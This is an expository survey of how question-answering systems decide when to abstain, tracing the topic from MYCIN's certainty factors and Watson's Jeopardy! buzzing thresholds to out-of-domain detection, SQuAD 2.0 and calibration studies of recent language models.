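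The new measure gives less weight to the first few answers, but it still averages over every level of coverage, including those the help desk would never use. A buyer who knows how the system will be used can ask for the selective risk at the required coverage, or for the highest coverage at which selective risk stays below 5%. These figures rest on fewer answers than an area does and vary more from one test set to the next, so researchers comparing methods in general have reason to keep using the area, even though a buyer has reason to ignore it.

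## How did expert systems and Watson handle questions they could not answer?

Chow's rule requires a reliable estimate of the probability that an answer is right. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied knowledge collected from specialists in a narrow field, did not have one. Whether they answered a question depended mainly on what their builders had put into them. IBM's Watson, which played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could estimate the probability because its engineers had trained it on thousands of old quiz questions with known answers.

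### How MYCIN reached an answer

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the mid-1970s, advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. It asked the doctor a series of questions and then recommended drugs and doses. It stored its knowledge as if–then rules, 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives one for an organism whose identity is still uncertain. If the organism is rod-shaped, needs oxygen and is "gram-negative" in a standard staining test, the rule assigns a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

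The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that a specialist attached to the rule. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To choose a treatment, it first had to determine which organisms needed treating, so it looked up the rules whose conclusions were about organisms. It then tried to determine whether each rule's conditions were true by using other rules or asking the doctor.

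The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real patient with meningitis. When prompted to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor types "WHY", and MYCIN displays the rule it is working on. Under this rule, if a patient is more than ten days old and has bacterial meningitis, no history of neurosurgery and no visible organisms in the stained sample, infection in hospital counts as evidence for *E. coli* with a strength of 0.75.

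Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains how such numbers combine. A rule with several conditions is only as certain as its least certain condition, and the program multiplies that figure by the rule's own factor. In the session, MYCIN had already concluded with a certainty of 0.98 that the infection was bacterial. If that was the least certain condition, *E. coli* gets $0.98\times0.75\approx0.74$, which is the figure in the typescript. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors $x$ and $y$, the combined factor is

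$$x+y-xy$$

A second rule with a strength of 0.5 would therefore raise 0.74 to 0.87. Further evidence brings the total closer to 1 but never past it.

During the session, the doctor entered "unknown" for four items, including whether the patient had focal neurological signs. MYCIN could still continue because it skips any rule whose conditions it cannot establish. It ended the session by listing four suspected organisms and recommending two antibiotics, ampicillin and gentamicin. It also recommended treatment for less likely organisms if their presence would change the choice of drugs. Doctors often have to prescribe for meningitis before the laboratory has identified the cause, so recommending nothing would have been dangerous.

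### Why a certainty factor did not show whether the rules fit

A certainty factor looks like a confidence score, but it is not a probability. Heckerman shows that it measures how far a piece of evidence changes a belief. Let $L$ be the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For evidence in favour of a conclusion, the certainty factor then corresponds to

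$$CF=1-\frac1L$$

A factor of 0.8 means that $L$ is 5, so the evidence multiplies the odds of the conclusion by five. A conclusion that had a 50% chance of being true beforehand now has an 83% chance, and one that had a 1% chance now has about a 5% chance. Because the same factor can accompany an answer that is probably right or one that is almost certainly wrong, a threshold on certainty factors could not replace Chow's threshold on the probability that an answer is correct.

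The combining formula also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people have died at Chernobyl. If each report has a factor of 0.5, the three combine to 0.875, even when they all come from one source and the second and third add no evidence.

Better arithmetic would have corrected these faults, and Heckerman recommends networks of ordinary probabilities instead. But it would not have enabled MYCIN to detect whether a patient's case belonged to its field, because every number in the system depends on the assumption that the rules cover what matters. In *Expert Systems*, Buchanan says the main organising principle of such programs is the separation of specialised knowledge from the methods that reason with it. This made the rules easy to inspect and change. It also meant that the reasoning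 procedure treated every case alike, so MYCIN would process an unsuitable case as long as the doctor could enter it.

In 1975 MYCIN used 65 characteristics to describe a patient and the associated cultures, organisms and drugs. Many of these characteristics had a fixed list of permitted values. Shortliffe acknowledged that they would describe a patient completely only if they included everything clinically relevant, and he called that "a dubious assumption at present".

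McCarthy (1984) wrote in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not the concepts of illness or death. A high certainty would have been justified, because tetracycline is a reasonable answer to the question of which drug works against this organism, but the doctor's question was how to save the patient.

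McCarthy assumed that a real physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. On this view, MYCIN did not need to be able to decline to answer, as long as its users understood its limits. But some of the specialists he consulted thought the program was fit only for experiments because it could not detect when a case fell outside those limits.

MYCIN did have one crude way of declining to answer. It checked the name of an organism against a list and replied "unrecognized response" if the name was missing, as it did for a new bacterium such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, which was understood only after the program was finished. This check caught organisms that the builders had never heard of, but not the cholera case, where the organism was on the list and the rules about it were inadequate. It also could not help when the doctor did not yet know the organism's name. MYCIN would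 have handled a patient with undiagnosed Legionnaires' disease as if the patient had one of the infections it had rules for.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, found the same weakness in most working expert systems, which often had no information about the limits of their knowledge. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases and diseases to drugs through short chains of rules. It had no model of how a disease produces symptoms or how a treatment cures it, so it had no way to check whether its conclusions made sense.

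### MYCIN's results inside its field

MYCIN did well within its field. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the others came from five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer had taken part.

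Evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable organism. The best specialist reached 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the ten cases suggest that the program was about as good as a specialist but do not show that it was better.

The 35% of ratings that were unfavourable partly reflect disagreement among the raters, so the figure is not an error rate. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight raters prescribed penicillin alone, while the other four raters wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

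A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules for meningitis chose the test cases and made sure they included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. But all ten patients had meningitis, so the test could not show how the program behaved outside its field. The 65% is compatible with McCarthy's cholera patient because MYCIN answered every case a doctor could enter, and its error rate depended on which cases the doctor chose.

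### When "not found" becomes "no"

Databases and logic programs of the same period often handled missing knowledge differently, by treating as false any statement they could not prove from their stored facts. Raymond Reiter named this the closed-world assumption in 1978. For example, if an airline's timetable lists no direct flight from Oslo to Lima, the system answers that there is none.

Treating every unrecorded fact as false is sensible for an airline's own timetable, because the airline knows all of its flights and doesn't have to store an entry for each one that does not exist. The assumption causes errors when the stored facts are incomplete, because the system then gives the same answer whether a fact is false or just missing. A hospital system that finds no record of a penicillin allergy would answer that the patient has none, even if nobody had ever asked the patient.

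The closed-world assumption makes a system answer every yes-or-no question. Suppose a database lists 90 of an airport's 100 routes, and users ask about all 100 routes and another 100 that do not exist. With the assumption, the system correctly confirms 90 routes, correctly denies 100 and wrongly denies 10, so its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 5%. Without the assumption, it confirms the 90 listed routes and declines the other 110 questions, so its coverage is 45% and its selective risk is zero.

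If a right answer earns one point, the assumption raises the score here as long as a wrong answer loses fewer than ten. A traveller would probably accept that. For the allergy record, where a wrong "no" could kill someone, the system should answer "unknown" unless somebody has recorded that the patient has no allergy.

The assumption also fails when a system has partial information. If its database records that a parcel is in either Leeds or York, the system can prove neither location, so it answers no to both and contradicts the database.

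MYCIN skipped rules whose conditions it could not establish, so it did not treat a missing finding as a negative one. But its list of organisms worked much like a closed world, because MYCIN could never output a cause that was not on the list.

### How much of their fields the early systems covered

William Woods and colleagues at Bolt Beranek and Newman built LUNAR to answer questions typed in English about chemical analyses of moon rocks. Geologists put 111 requests to it at a lunar science conference in 1971. It handled 78% satisfactorily, failed on 12% because of clerical mistakes such as faulty dictionary entries, and failed on 10% because it could not analyse or interpret the sentence properly. Correcting the clerical mistakes would have raised its success rate to about 90%. The geologists were specialists asking about data they understood, so the success rate reflects how much of their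 English LUNAR could handle more than how many subjects it covered.

R1, later called XCON, worked in an even more orderly field. The Digital Equipment Corporation used it to check customers' orders for VAX computers and to fix incomplete or inconsistent orders by adding or replacing parts. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders. This figure measures coverage, and they do not give a matching error rate. A manufacturer can reach such coverage because it decides what it sells, which limits the domain to its catalogue. Even so, the company had to keep extending the system, which grew from about 750 rules in the first prototype to about 3,500.

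Medicine has no such catalogue. In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues tested four commercial programs for diagnosis in internal medicine (Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR) on 105 difficult cases based on real patients. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. For the 63 cases whose diagnoses were in all four programs' knowledge bases, the range was roughly 70% to 90%.

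A program cannot list a diagnosis that its knowledge base does not contain, so some decline on the full set was inevitable. The program still produced a list when the true diagnosis was missing from its knowledge base, and this was a more serious problem for doctors because they could not tell from the ranking alone whether the program could have listed the right diagnosis. This was less harmful than a single wrong answer because the lists were meant as suggestions for a physician to sift.

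### How Watson turned evidence into one number

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants hear a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may respond. A right response earns the clue's value in dollars, while a wrong one loses the same amount and lets the others try. A contestant who does not buzz loses nothing, so players do better if they know when to stay silent. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated that to compete, a computer would have to answer about 70% of the clues, with more than 80% of its answers right, in three seconds or less.

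DeepQA, the software behind Watson, first analysed the clue, for instance to find the word that indicates the type of answer required. It then searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts and collected several hundred candidate answers. The engineers tuned this search until the top 250 candidates included the right answer for about 85% of clues. For the other 15% or so, Watson had practically no chance of being right, and it could avoid a mistake only if its confidence score was low enough that it didn't answer.

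A quick filter reduced the candidates to about 100. Watson then looked for more evidence on each one, often by adding the candidate to the words of the clue and searching again. More than 50 scoring programs assessed the results. One clue asked who "was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and a retrieved passage stated that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally, but one that compares the grammar of the two sentences rates Nixon higher because he received the pardon. For another clue, about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a scorer that checks dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes.

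Watson next merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores. At this point each candidate had a long list of scores $x_1,x_2,\dots$ on different scales. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, describe how a standard statistical method, logistic regression, turned the list into one confidence value:

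$$E=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i x_i,\qquad \text{confidence}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-E}}$$

The weights $\beta_i$ determine how much each kind of evidence counts. A total of $E=0$ gives a confidence of 50%, $E=2$ gives 88%, and $E=-2$ gives 12%. Watson chose the candidate with the highest confidence as its answer.

The engineers ran the system on 25,000 clues from past shows, marked each candidate as right or wrong, and used regression to find the weights that best predicted the marks. Scorers that had often given wrong answers high scores received little weight. The engineers also tried more complicated methods, including neural networks and decision trees, but logistic regression consistently worked best. Watson's 80% was an estimate of how often answers with similar evidence had turned out to be right, whereas the 0.8 in MYCIN's rule was a specialist's judgement about the strength of some evidence.

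### When Watson buzzed

Watson buzzed if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which was about 50% for most of a game. A wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns, so the penalty is 1 and Chow's rule gives a threshold of exactly 50%. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) explain in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* why the best threshold in a real game is somewhat different.

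Staying silent leaves the clue to the opponents, which lowers the confidence at which buzzing is worthwhile. Simulations favoured buzzing at less than 50% confidence early in a game. But a wrong answer can give away the right one. If a clue concerns a university in New Jersey and the first player wrongly says Princeton, the next can be fairly sure that it is Rutgers. Watson was also slightly overconfident when its confidence was around 50%. Tesauro and colleagues concluded that the default threshold may have been prudent.

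Near the end of a game, the threshold could change a lot. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, with one $800 clue left before the final round. A leader with more than twice the second-placed player's score cannot lose in the final round without betting too much. Watson had such a lead and would have kept it even after a wrong answer, with $27,200 against $13,500. If Watson stayed silent or answered wrongly, the second-placed player could stay in contention only by answering the clue correctly. A right answer from Watson would prevent this. The best threshold was therefore zero, and Watson could safely guess.

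A small change in the score could greatly change how confident Watson needed to be before buzzing. With opponents on 13,000 and 6,600 dollars and a final clue worth 2,000, the best confidence threshold was 12% if Watson had just under 13,000 dollars and 65% if it had just over. In other positions, it should not have buzzed at any level of confidence. Watson estimated whether an answer was right without using the scores, and considered them only when weighing the consequences of an error. This separation let it change its threshold from one clue to the next without retraining.

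### From the first attempt to the level of champions

IBM already had a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which had been among the best in the TREC evaluations. A small team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 clues. It answered 13% correctly, and even among the 5% of clues where it was most confident, only 47% of its answers were right.

In two simpler experiments, a system based on text search got more questions right than one based on a database when both had to answer everything. But the text-search system's precision (the share of given answers that are right) hardly rose when it answered only the questions where its confidence was highest. The database system was more precise on the few questions where it found a match, but its precision fell quickly as it answered more. Watson needed both the breadth of text search and a confidence score that could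 identify the answers likely to be right.

The team adopted the DeepQA design in late 2007 and measured a new version every few months. The table gives the results that Ferrucci and colleagues report as numbers, along with those of Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004. The last three columns, calculated from the first two, show points per 100 clues if every clue is worth one point.

| System or player | Share answered | Precision | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
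|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers | 5% | 47% | 2.4 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| PIQUANT, all answers | 100% | 13% | 13 | 87 | −74 |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% | 49 | 21 | 28 |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% | 59.5 | 10.5 | 49 |
| Ken Jennings, 2004 | 62% | 92% | 57 | 5 | 52 |

From 2008 to 2010, DeepQA halved its errors while answering the same share of clues. Moving the threshold could not have done this, so the whole curve had improved. The gain came partly from finding more right answers and partly from ranking them better, and some components did both. Murdock and Tesauro compared Watson with and without a group of components that check whether a candidate is the right type of thing, such as a city or a person. These components raised precision when Watson answered every clue, and raised it more when Watson could skip the 30% of clues with the lowest confidence.

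Ferrucci and colleagues imply that DeepQA was around 70% accurate in 2010 when it answered every clue. If so, roughly 10 of the 30 answers it withheld per 100 clues would have been right and 20 wrong. With a penalty of 1, giving those answers would have lowered its score by about 10 points.

The comparison with human players is less exact because a player's share includes only the clues where he beat two opponents to the buzzer, while DeepQA's 70% comes from tests without opponents. Winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues with a precision of 85% to 95%. Jennings presumably knew the answers to more than the 62% of clues he answered. In 2010 Watson was winning 64% of its practice games against former contestants, but Ferrucci and colleagues did not yet consider it good enough to face the very best.

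In February 2011 Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, another champion, over two games. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, it won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. The tests on more than 2,000 clues that Watson had not seen before are better evidence of how well it answered questions. Two games show little about that, since large bets and luck can decide them.

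### "What is Toronto?????"

Watson's best-known mistake came in the final round of the first game, where every contestant has to respond. The clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Both human players correctly wrote Chicago. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with the five question marks indicating low confidence.

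Mind Matters (2019) quotes the journalist Stephen Baker's account, in which Watson gave Toronto a confidence of 14% and Chicago 11%. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* puts its confidence in Toronto at about 30%. Either figure was below the threshold for buzzing on an ordinary clue, so viewers saw an answer that Watson would normally have withheld.

David Ferrucci, who led the project, gave several reasons for the error, according to eWeek. Category names in *Jeopardy!* are often only loosely related to the answers, so Watson had learned from thousands of past clues to give them little weight, but the category mattered for this one. There are also several places called Toronto in the United States, and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League.

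Baker also recounts that the team had considered letting Watson say it did not know. In the final round this would have gained nothing, because a player who gives no answer loses the bet, as with a wrong answer. When declining is penalized as heavily as an error, the threshold from Chow's rule falls to zero. Watson had bet 947 dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM’s Watson on ‘Jeopardy’* (2011). If its 14% confidence was accurate, guessing would lose 682 dollars on average, while leaving the answer blank would lose all 947.

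Players could limit their loss from a doubtful answer only through the bet, which they had to place after seeing the category but before seeing the clue. Watson could therefore base its bet on the score and the type of question, but not on the strength of its evidence for this particular answer. The question marks showed the audience that Watson had little confidence in the answer, which the rules did not take into account.

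### A boundary fixed by hand and a boundary learned from errors

Developers of an expert system had to decide in advance which cases it would accept, with the advantage that users could inspect those limits. A doctor using MYCIN could type two question marks to see every response it would recognise for the current question, and the message "unrecognized response" at least showed why the program could not continue. Watson's confidence was a sum of many weighted scores, and a low value did not show whether the clue was obscure, the sources were incomplete or the program had misinterpreted the sentence.

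People could also correct a hand-made boundary after errors, but each correction took work. A group at the Digital Equipment Corporation sorted the problems users reported with XCON into types, such as wrong descriptions of parts and gaps in the rules, and assigned each type to a particular person. Bobrow and colleagues estimated that turning the prototype into a product took over 50 person-years. Of the roughly 2,500 rules added in that time, about 35% dealt with new types of computer.

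Watson's engineers could adjust its boundary by rerunning the regression on past clues. Nobody had to foresee which questions would be too hard, because the weights reflected where earlier answers had gone wrong. This method requires many old questions with known answers, which a television quiz has and a doctor's practice usually does not. It also requires new questions to resemble the old ones. In 2010, DeepQA answered 51% of TREC's questions correctly before IBM adapted it to them, partly by training it on TREC questions, and 67% afterwards. These figures measure only accuracy, so they do not show how far off the confidence scores were before the adaptation. But the regression had no separate way to detect that a question came from somewhere other than a quiz show.

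This did not matter for the match, because IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues that needed spoken instructions from the host. Watson learned which of the remaining *Jeopardy!* clues to skip.

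## How can a system recognise a question outside its domain?

Most systems, unlike Watson on *Jeopardy!*, receive a wider range of questions than their developers collected. A question can fall outside a system's domain in at least four ways.

| Problem | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar topic | A question about a news story, put to a system trained on Wikipedia passages | An answer, if it is likely to be right |
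| Unsupported request | "How are my sports teams doing", typed to an assistant for banking and travel | A message about what the assistant can do |
| Answer missing from the source | The name of a 1937 treaty, when the passage mentions the treaty without naming it | A statement that the passage does not give the name |
| False premise | The population of "the Big Apple, the capital of Brazil" | A correction, with the answer if there is one |

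More training might enable a system to answer the question about the news story, but the passage would still lack the treaty's name, which another source might supply. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions in six languages by cause. Some had answers elsewhere on the web that the search had missed, while others rested on a false premise.

A question with a false premise can sometimes still be answered. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test for systems that answer from supplied text, includes a question about the population of the Big Apple that contains a mistake about Brazil. The expected answer is New York's 8.5 million inhabitants, because the mistake doesn't affect it. A question about when Brazil moved its capital to New York would have no answer, because the move never happened. *AbstentionBench*, a broader test of whether systems decline to answer,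 includes both false premises and missing information.

### Requests the system does not serve

Software assistants usually sort each request into one of a fixed list of "intents", such as transferring money or telling a joke. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of whether such software notices a request that fits none of them. The test, now known as CLINC150, has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and another 1,200 that are out of scope. Many of the out-of-scope requests resemble supported ones. For example, a request to text the user's mother is supported, but a request to create a contact for her is not.

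The best classifier for supported requests was BERT, an early language model that developers could retrain for a particular task. Larson and colleagues first trained it with 100 out-of-scope examples as an extra category. It sorted 96.9% of supported requests correctly but recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. When they instead had it decline requests if its probability fell below a threshold, the figures were 96.2% and 52.3%. The highest out-of-scope recognition rate in any of their tests was 66%, achieved by Rasa, a commercial-style toolkit trained with 250 out-of-scope examples. Rasa sorted 90.9% of supported requests correctly in that test.

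Whether BERT's threshold is worth using depends on what share of requests are out of scope. The test set contains 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 out-of-scope ones, and the threshold catches 120 more out-of-scope requests but mishandles about 32 more supported ones. If only 1% of 10,000 real requests were out of scope, it would catch 12 more of those and mishandle about 69 more supported ones. Larson and colleagues consider an irrelevant response more harmful than an unnecessary "please try again", but at 1% it would have to be almost six times as harmful for the threshold to be worth using.

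Thresholds could also fail when training data was scarce or uneven. Rasa's threshold caught 31.2% of out-of-scope requests with the full training set, 1% with half as many examples per intent, and none when some intents had far fewer examples than others. More out-of-scope examples could help, but collecting them takes expert work. When Larson and colleagues asked people to write out-of-scope requests, about 31% of the requests were in scope.

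### Questions the passage cannot answer

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested systems that answer by copying words from a paragraph. Every question in the earlier Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question. For SQuAD 2.0, the researchers paid people to write 53,775 questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to be about the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asked for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentioned but did not name. The plausible wrong answer was the Bald Eagle Protection Act, a 1940 law mentioned in the same sentence.

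On a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, the best system tested scored 85.8 on the old questions and 66.3 on the new mixture of answerable and unanswerable ones. People scored 89.5. A program that declined every question would have scored 48.9, because almost half of the test questions had no answer. About half of the systems' wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the tempting but incorrect phrases, so the systems often chose a plausible phrase without checking that it answered the question.

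How unanswerable questions are made strongly affects the results. When Rajpurkar and colleagues used unanswerable questions generated by a program, the best scores were at least 15 points higher than on those written by people. A test with easy unanswerable questions can therefore make a system seem much better at declining to answer than it is. Progress on SQuAD 2.0 was still fast, and *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that a system based on BERT reached a score of 83.

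### Preparing for unknown questions with known ones

A system may be able to answer some questions on unfamiliar topics, so declining them all would lose correct answers. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied how to choose which of these questions to answer. Their experiment is dated because it used a version of BERT that could only copy phrases from a passage, but it clearly shows why a confidence score can fail when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed.

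Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on the original SQuAD and tested it on 4,000 more SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. The other datasets were based on news articles, trivia, old *Jeopardy!* clues, web searches, and questions that require combining several facts. BERT correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, between 40% and 48% of the questions in four of the other datasets, and 18% of the *Jeopardy!* clues.

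The simplest confidence score was the probability that BERT gave to its chosen answer. Among answers with a probability of 60%, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and 45% if it came from elsewhere. A threshold treats these answers alike, so the system gave too many bad answers to out-of-domain questions and withheld too many good answers to SQuAD questions. Rescaling all the probabilities by the same rule would not help, because the out-of-domain answers needed lower scores relative to the SQuAD answers. When the test contained only SQuAD questions or only out-of-domain ones, BERT's probabilities worked about as well as the better method described next.

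That method adds a second model, called a calibrator, that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. It uses seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities for possible answers. The calibrator is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It was trained on BERT's right and wrong answers to 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other datasets.

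The out-of-domain questions used for training came from a different dataset than those used for testing. A calibrator might be trained on news questions and tested on trivia. This imitates the situation of a developer who can't predict what users will ask but can collect some questions that differ from the original training data. Kamath and colleagues averaged the results over all 20 pairings of a known dataset with an unknown one.

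| Method | Coverage at 80% right | Coverage at 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, after also training BERT on the known dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the SQuAD-trained BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

When 80% of the answers given are correct, the full method answers about 45 of every 100 questions correctly, compared with 39 when BERT's own probability is used to decide which questions to answer. Adding a calibrator accounted for about two thirds of the gain in coverage, and training it on out-of-domain examples added the remaining 2.4 percentage points. Those examples were more useful for training the calibrator to predict BERT's errors than for training BERT to answer questions.

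The benefit depended on how closely the known dataset resembled the unknown one. Trivia questions helped with *Jeopardy!* clues and vice versa, and both datasets used snippets from web pages as passages. No other dataset helped much with the questions that combine several facts. Passage length was one of the calibrator's most useful features, and removing it reduced coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Because passage lengths differ greatly between datasets, the calibrator may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart by length. If so, it would help less with real users whose questions inside and outside the system's domain come with passages of similar length.

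The 80% target also applies to the two groups combined, and their results differed widely. The full method answered about 76% of the SQuAD questions, with 89% of those answers right, and about 36% of the out-of-domain questions, with 60% right. Someone who asked only out-of-domain questions would therefore find about 40% of the answers wrong, twice the overall rate of 20%.

### Detecting unfamiliar questions and predicting errors

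Kamath and colleagues also trained a detector on the same features to estimate whether a question came from SQuAD, and used that estimate as the confidence score. At 80% accuracy, its coverage was 37.9%, about ten points lower than with BERT's own probability. Even a perfect detector would have reached only about 50% coverage. It would accept every SQuAD question, including the 19% that BERT got wrong, and reject nearly all of the out-of-domain questions, 39% of which BERT answered correctly on average.

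Recognising unanswerable questions is a different task from recognising out-of-domain ones. Kamath and colleagues used their calibrator to decide which SQuAD 2.0 questions had no answer, and the resulting system was right on 54.0% of questions. Declining every question would have been right on 48.9%. The treaty question looks like any other SQuAD question, so neither its topic nor its style indicates that the answer is missing.

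Research on image classifiers shows how better detection of unfamiliar inputs can let through more errors. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) consider a classifier that receives both familiar images and images of things outside its categories. If a classifier for pet breeds receives a picture of a car, any answer is wrong. The system should therefore accept the pets it will classify correctly and decline the cars, along with any pets it will misclassify. A plain detector instead aims to separate the cars from all the pets, including those the classifier will misclassify.

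Xia and Bouganis compared the classifier's top probability with a score called energy, which is calculated from the network's outputs before they are converted into probabilities. In one of their tests, energy was better at detecting unfamiliar images, but only because it scored misclassified familiar images more like correctly classified ones. It was no better at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones. A system that used energy would therefore have given more wrong answers while answering the same share of the images it classified correctly.

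Their own method, SIRC, combines the probability $p$ with a separate measure of how unusual the image looks to the network. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which this measure falls below its average for familiar images. With their recommended settings, SIRC ranks answers by a doubt score, and the system declines when the score is too high:

$$\text{doubt}=(1-p)\left(1+e^{\,z-3}\right)$$

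For an ordinary image, $z$ is near zero and the second factor is about 1.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on $p$. An answer with a probability of 90% has a doubt of about 0.11. At the same probability, the doubt rises to 0.20 if the image is three standard deviations below average, and to 0.84 if it is five below. An ordinary image would have a doubt of 0.84 only if the answer's probability were about 20%. The second measure has a large effect on very unusual images and little effect on the ranking of the rest. But if the network gives an answer a probability of 100%, the doubt is zero however unusual the image is.

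SIRC matched or beat the plain probability across various networks and image collections, while existing detectors did not do so consistently. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) describes SIRC as effective but heuristic, and aims to derive a rule from theory. Any such rule has to weigh errors on unfamiliar inputs against errors on familiar ones, and the best method also depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs, which the developer seldom knows.

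Refusing every question outside the system's domain suits an assistant with 150 intents, because none of those intents is right for an out-of-scope request. It suits open question answering less well, since BERT could answer many of the out-of-domain questions in Kamath's test.

### Language models and changes of dataset

Today's language models are trained on so much text that few topics are entirely new to them. But developers often fit a confidence score or threshold using a much smaller set of questions, and the score or threshold may not work on other questions.

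Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with Qwen3-14B, an open model. They kept its answers fixed and trained an additional component, the selector, to predict which were right. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions in TriviaQA, the trivia collection Kamath and colleagues also used. For comparison, they asked the original model whether each of its answers was true and calibrated the probability it gave to "True". In one test, both methods had to decide whether each answer was more than 65% likely to be right. In another, the threshold was 85%.

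On new TriviaQA questions, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 26 right answers instead of 16, with between 4 and 5 wrong answers in both cases. Terven and colleagues then applied the unchanged selector to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. It still did better than the original model's judgement of its own answers, but worse than declining every question. So for at least one of the two thresholds, its answers were right less often than the threshold required.

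Some of those answers may have been right, because the automatic grading accepted only listed answers. The selector was trained on only one dataset, so the experiment does not show whether the remedy proposed by Kamath and colleagues would have helped. It does show that a large gain on one set of factual questions does not guarantee that a system will be useful on another, even when both sets consist of short questions in English.

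A change of dataset can also make a system too cautious. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on the MMLU-Pro exam questions and applied them to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Their Qwen and Gemma models then answered no questions. Coverage was also zero when they moved from NQ-Open to TriviaQA, which they attributed to differences between the two datasets. Those differences can't be the whole explanation, because coverage was still zero when they set the threshold using TriviaQA questions alone.

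*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a better result from training a language model itself to decline to answer. The behaviour carried over to questions about little-known subjects outside the training domains. But models hardly ever declined exam questions from MMLU, perhaps because the multiple-choice format makes a question look answerable or because the questions had appeared in the training data.

### When a name is familiar but the fact is not

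A language model may also have an internal signal of whether it recognises the subject of a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate components. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some components were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, a component for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan".

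Ferrando and colleagues changed the strength of these components to test whether they affect the model's answers. Strengthening the unknown-name component made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the component made the model decline much less often. They had found the components in the version of the model trained only to predict text, so later training as a chatbot seems to have connected an existing signal to declining.

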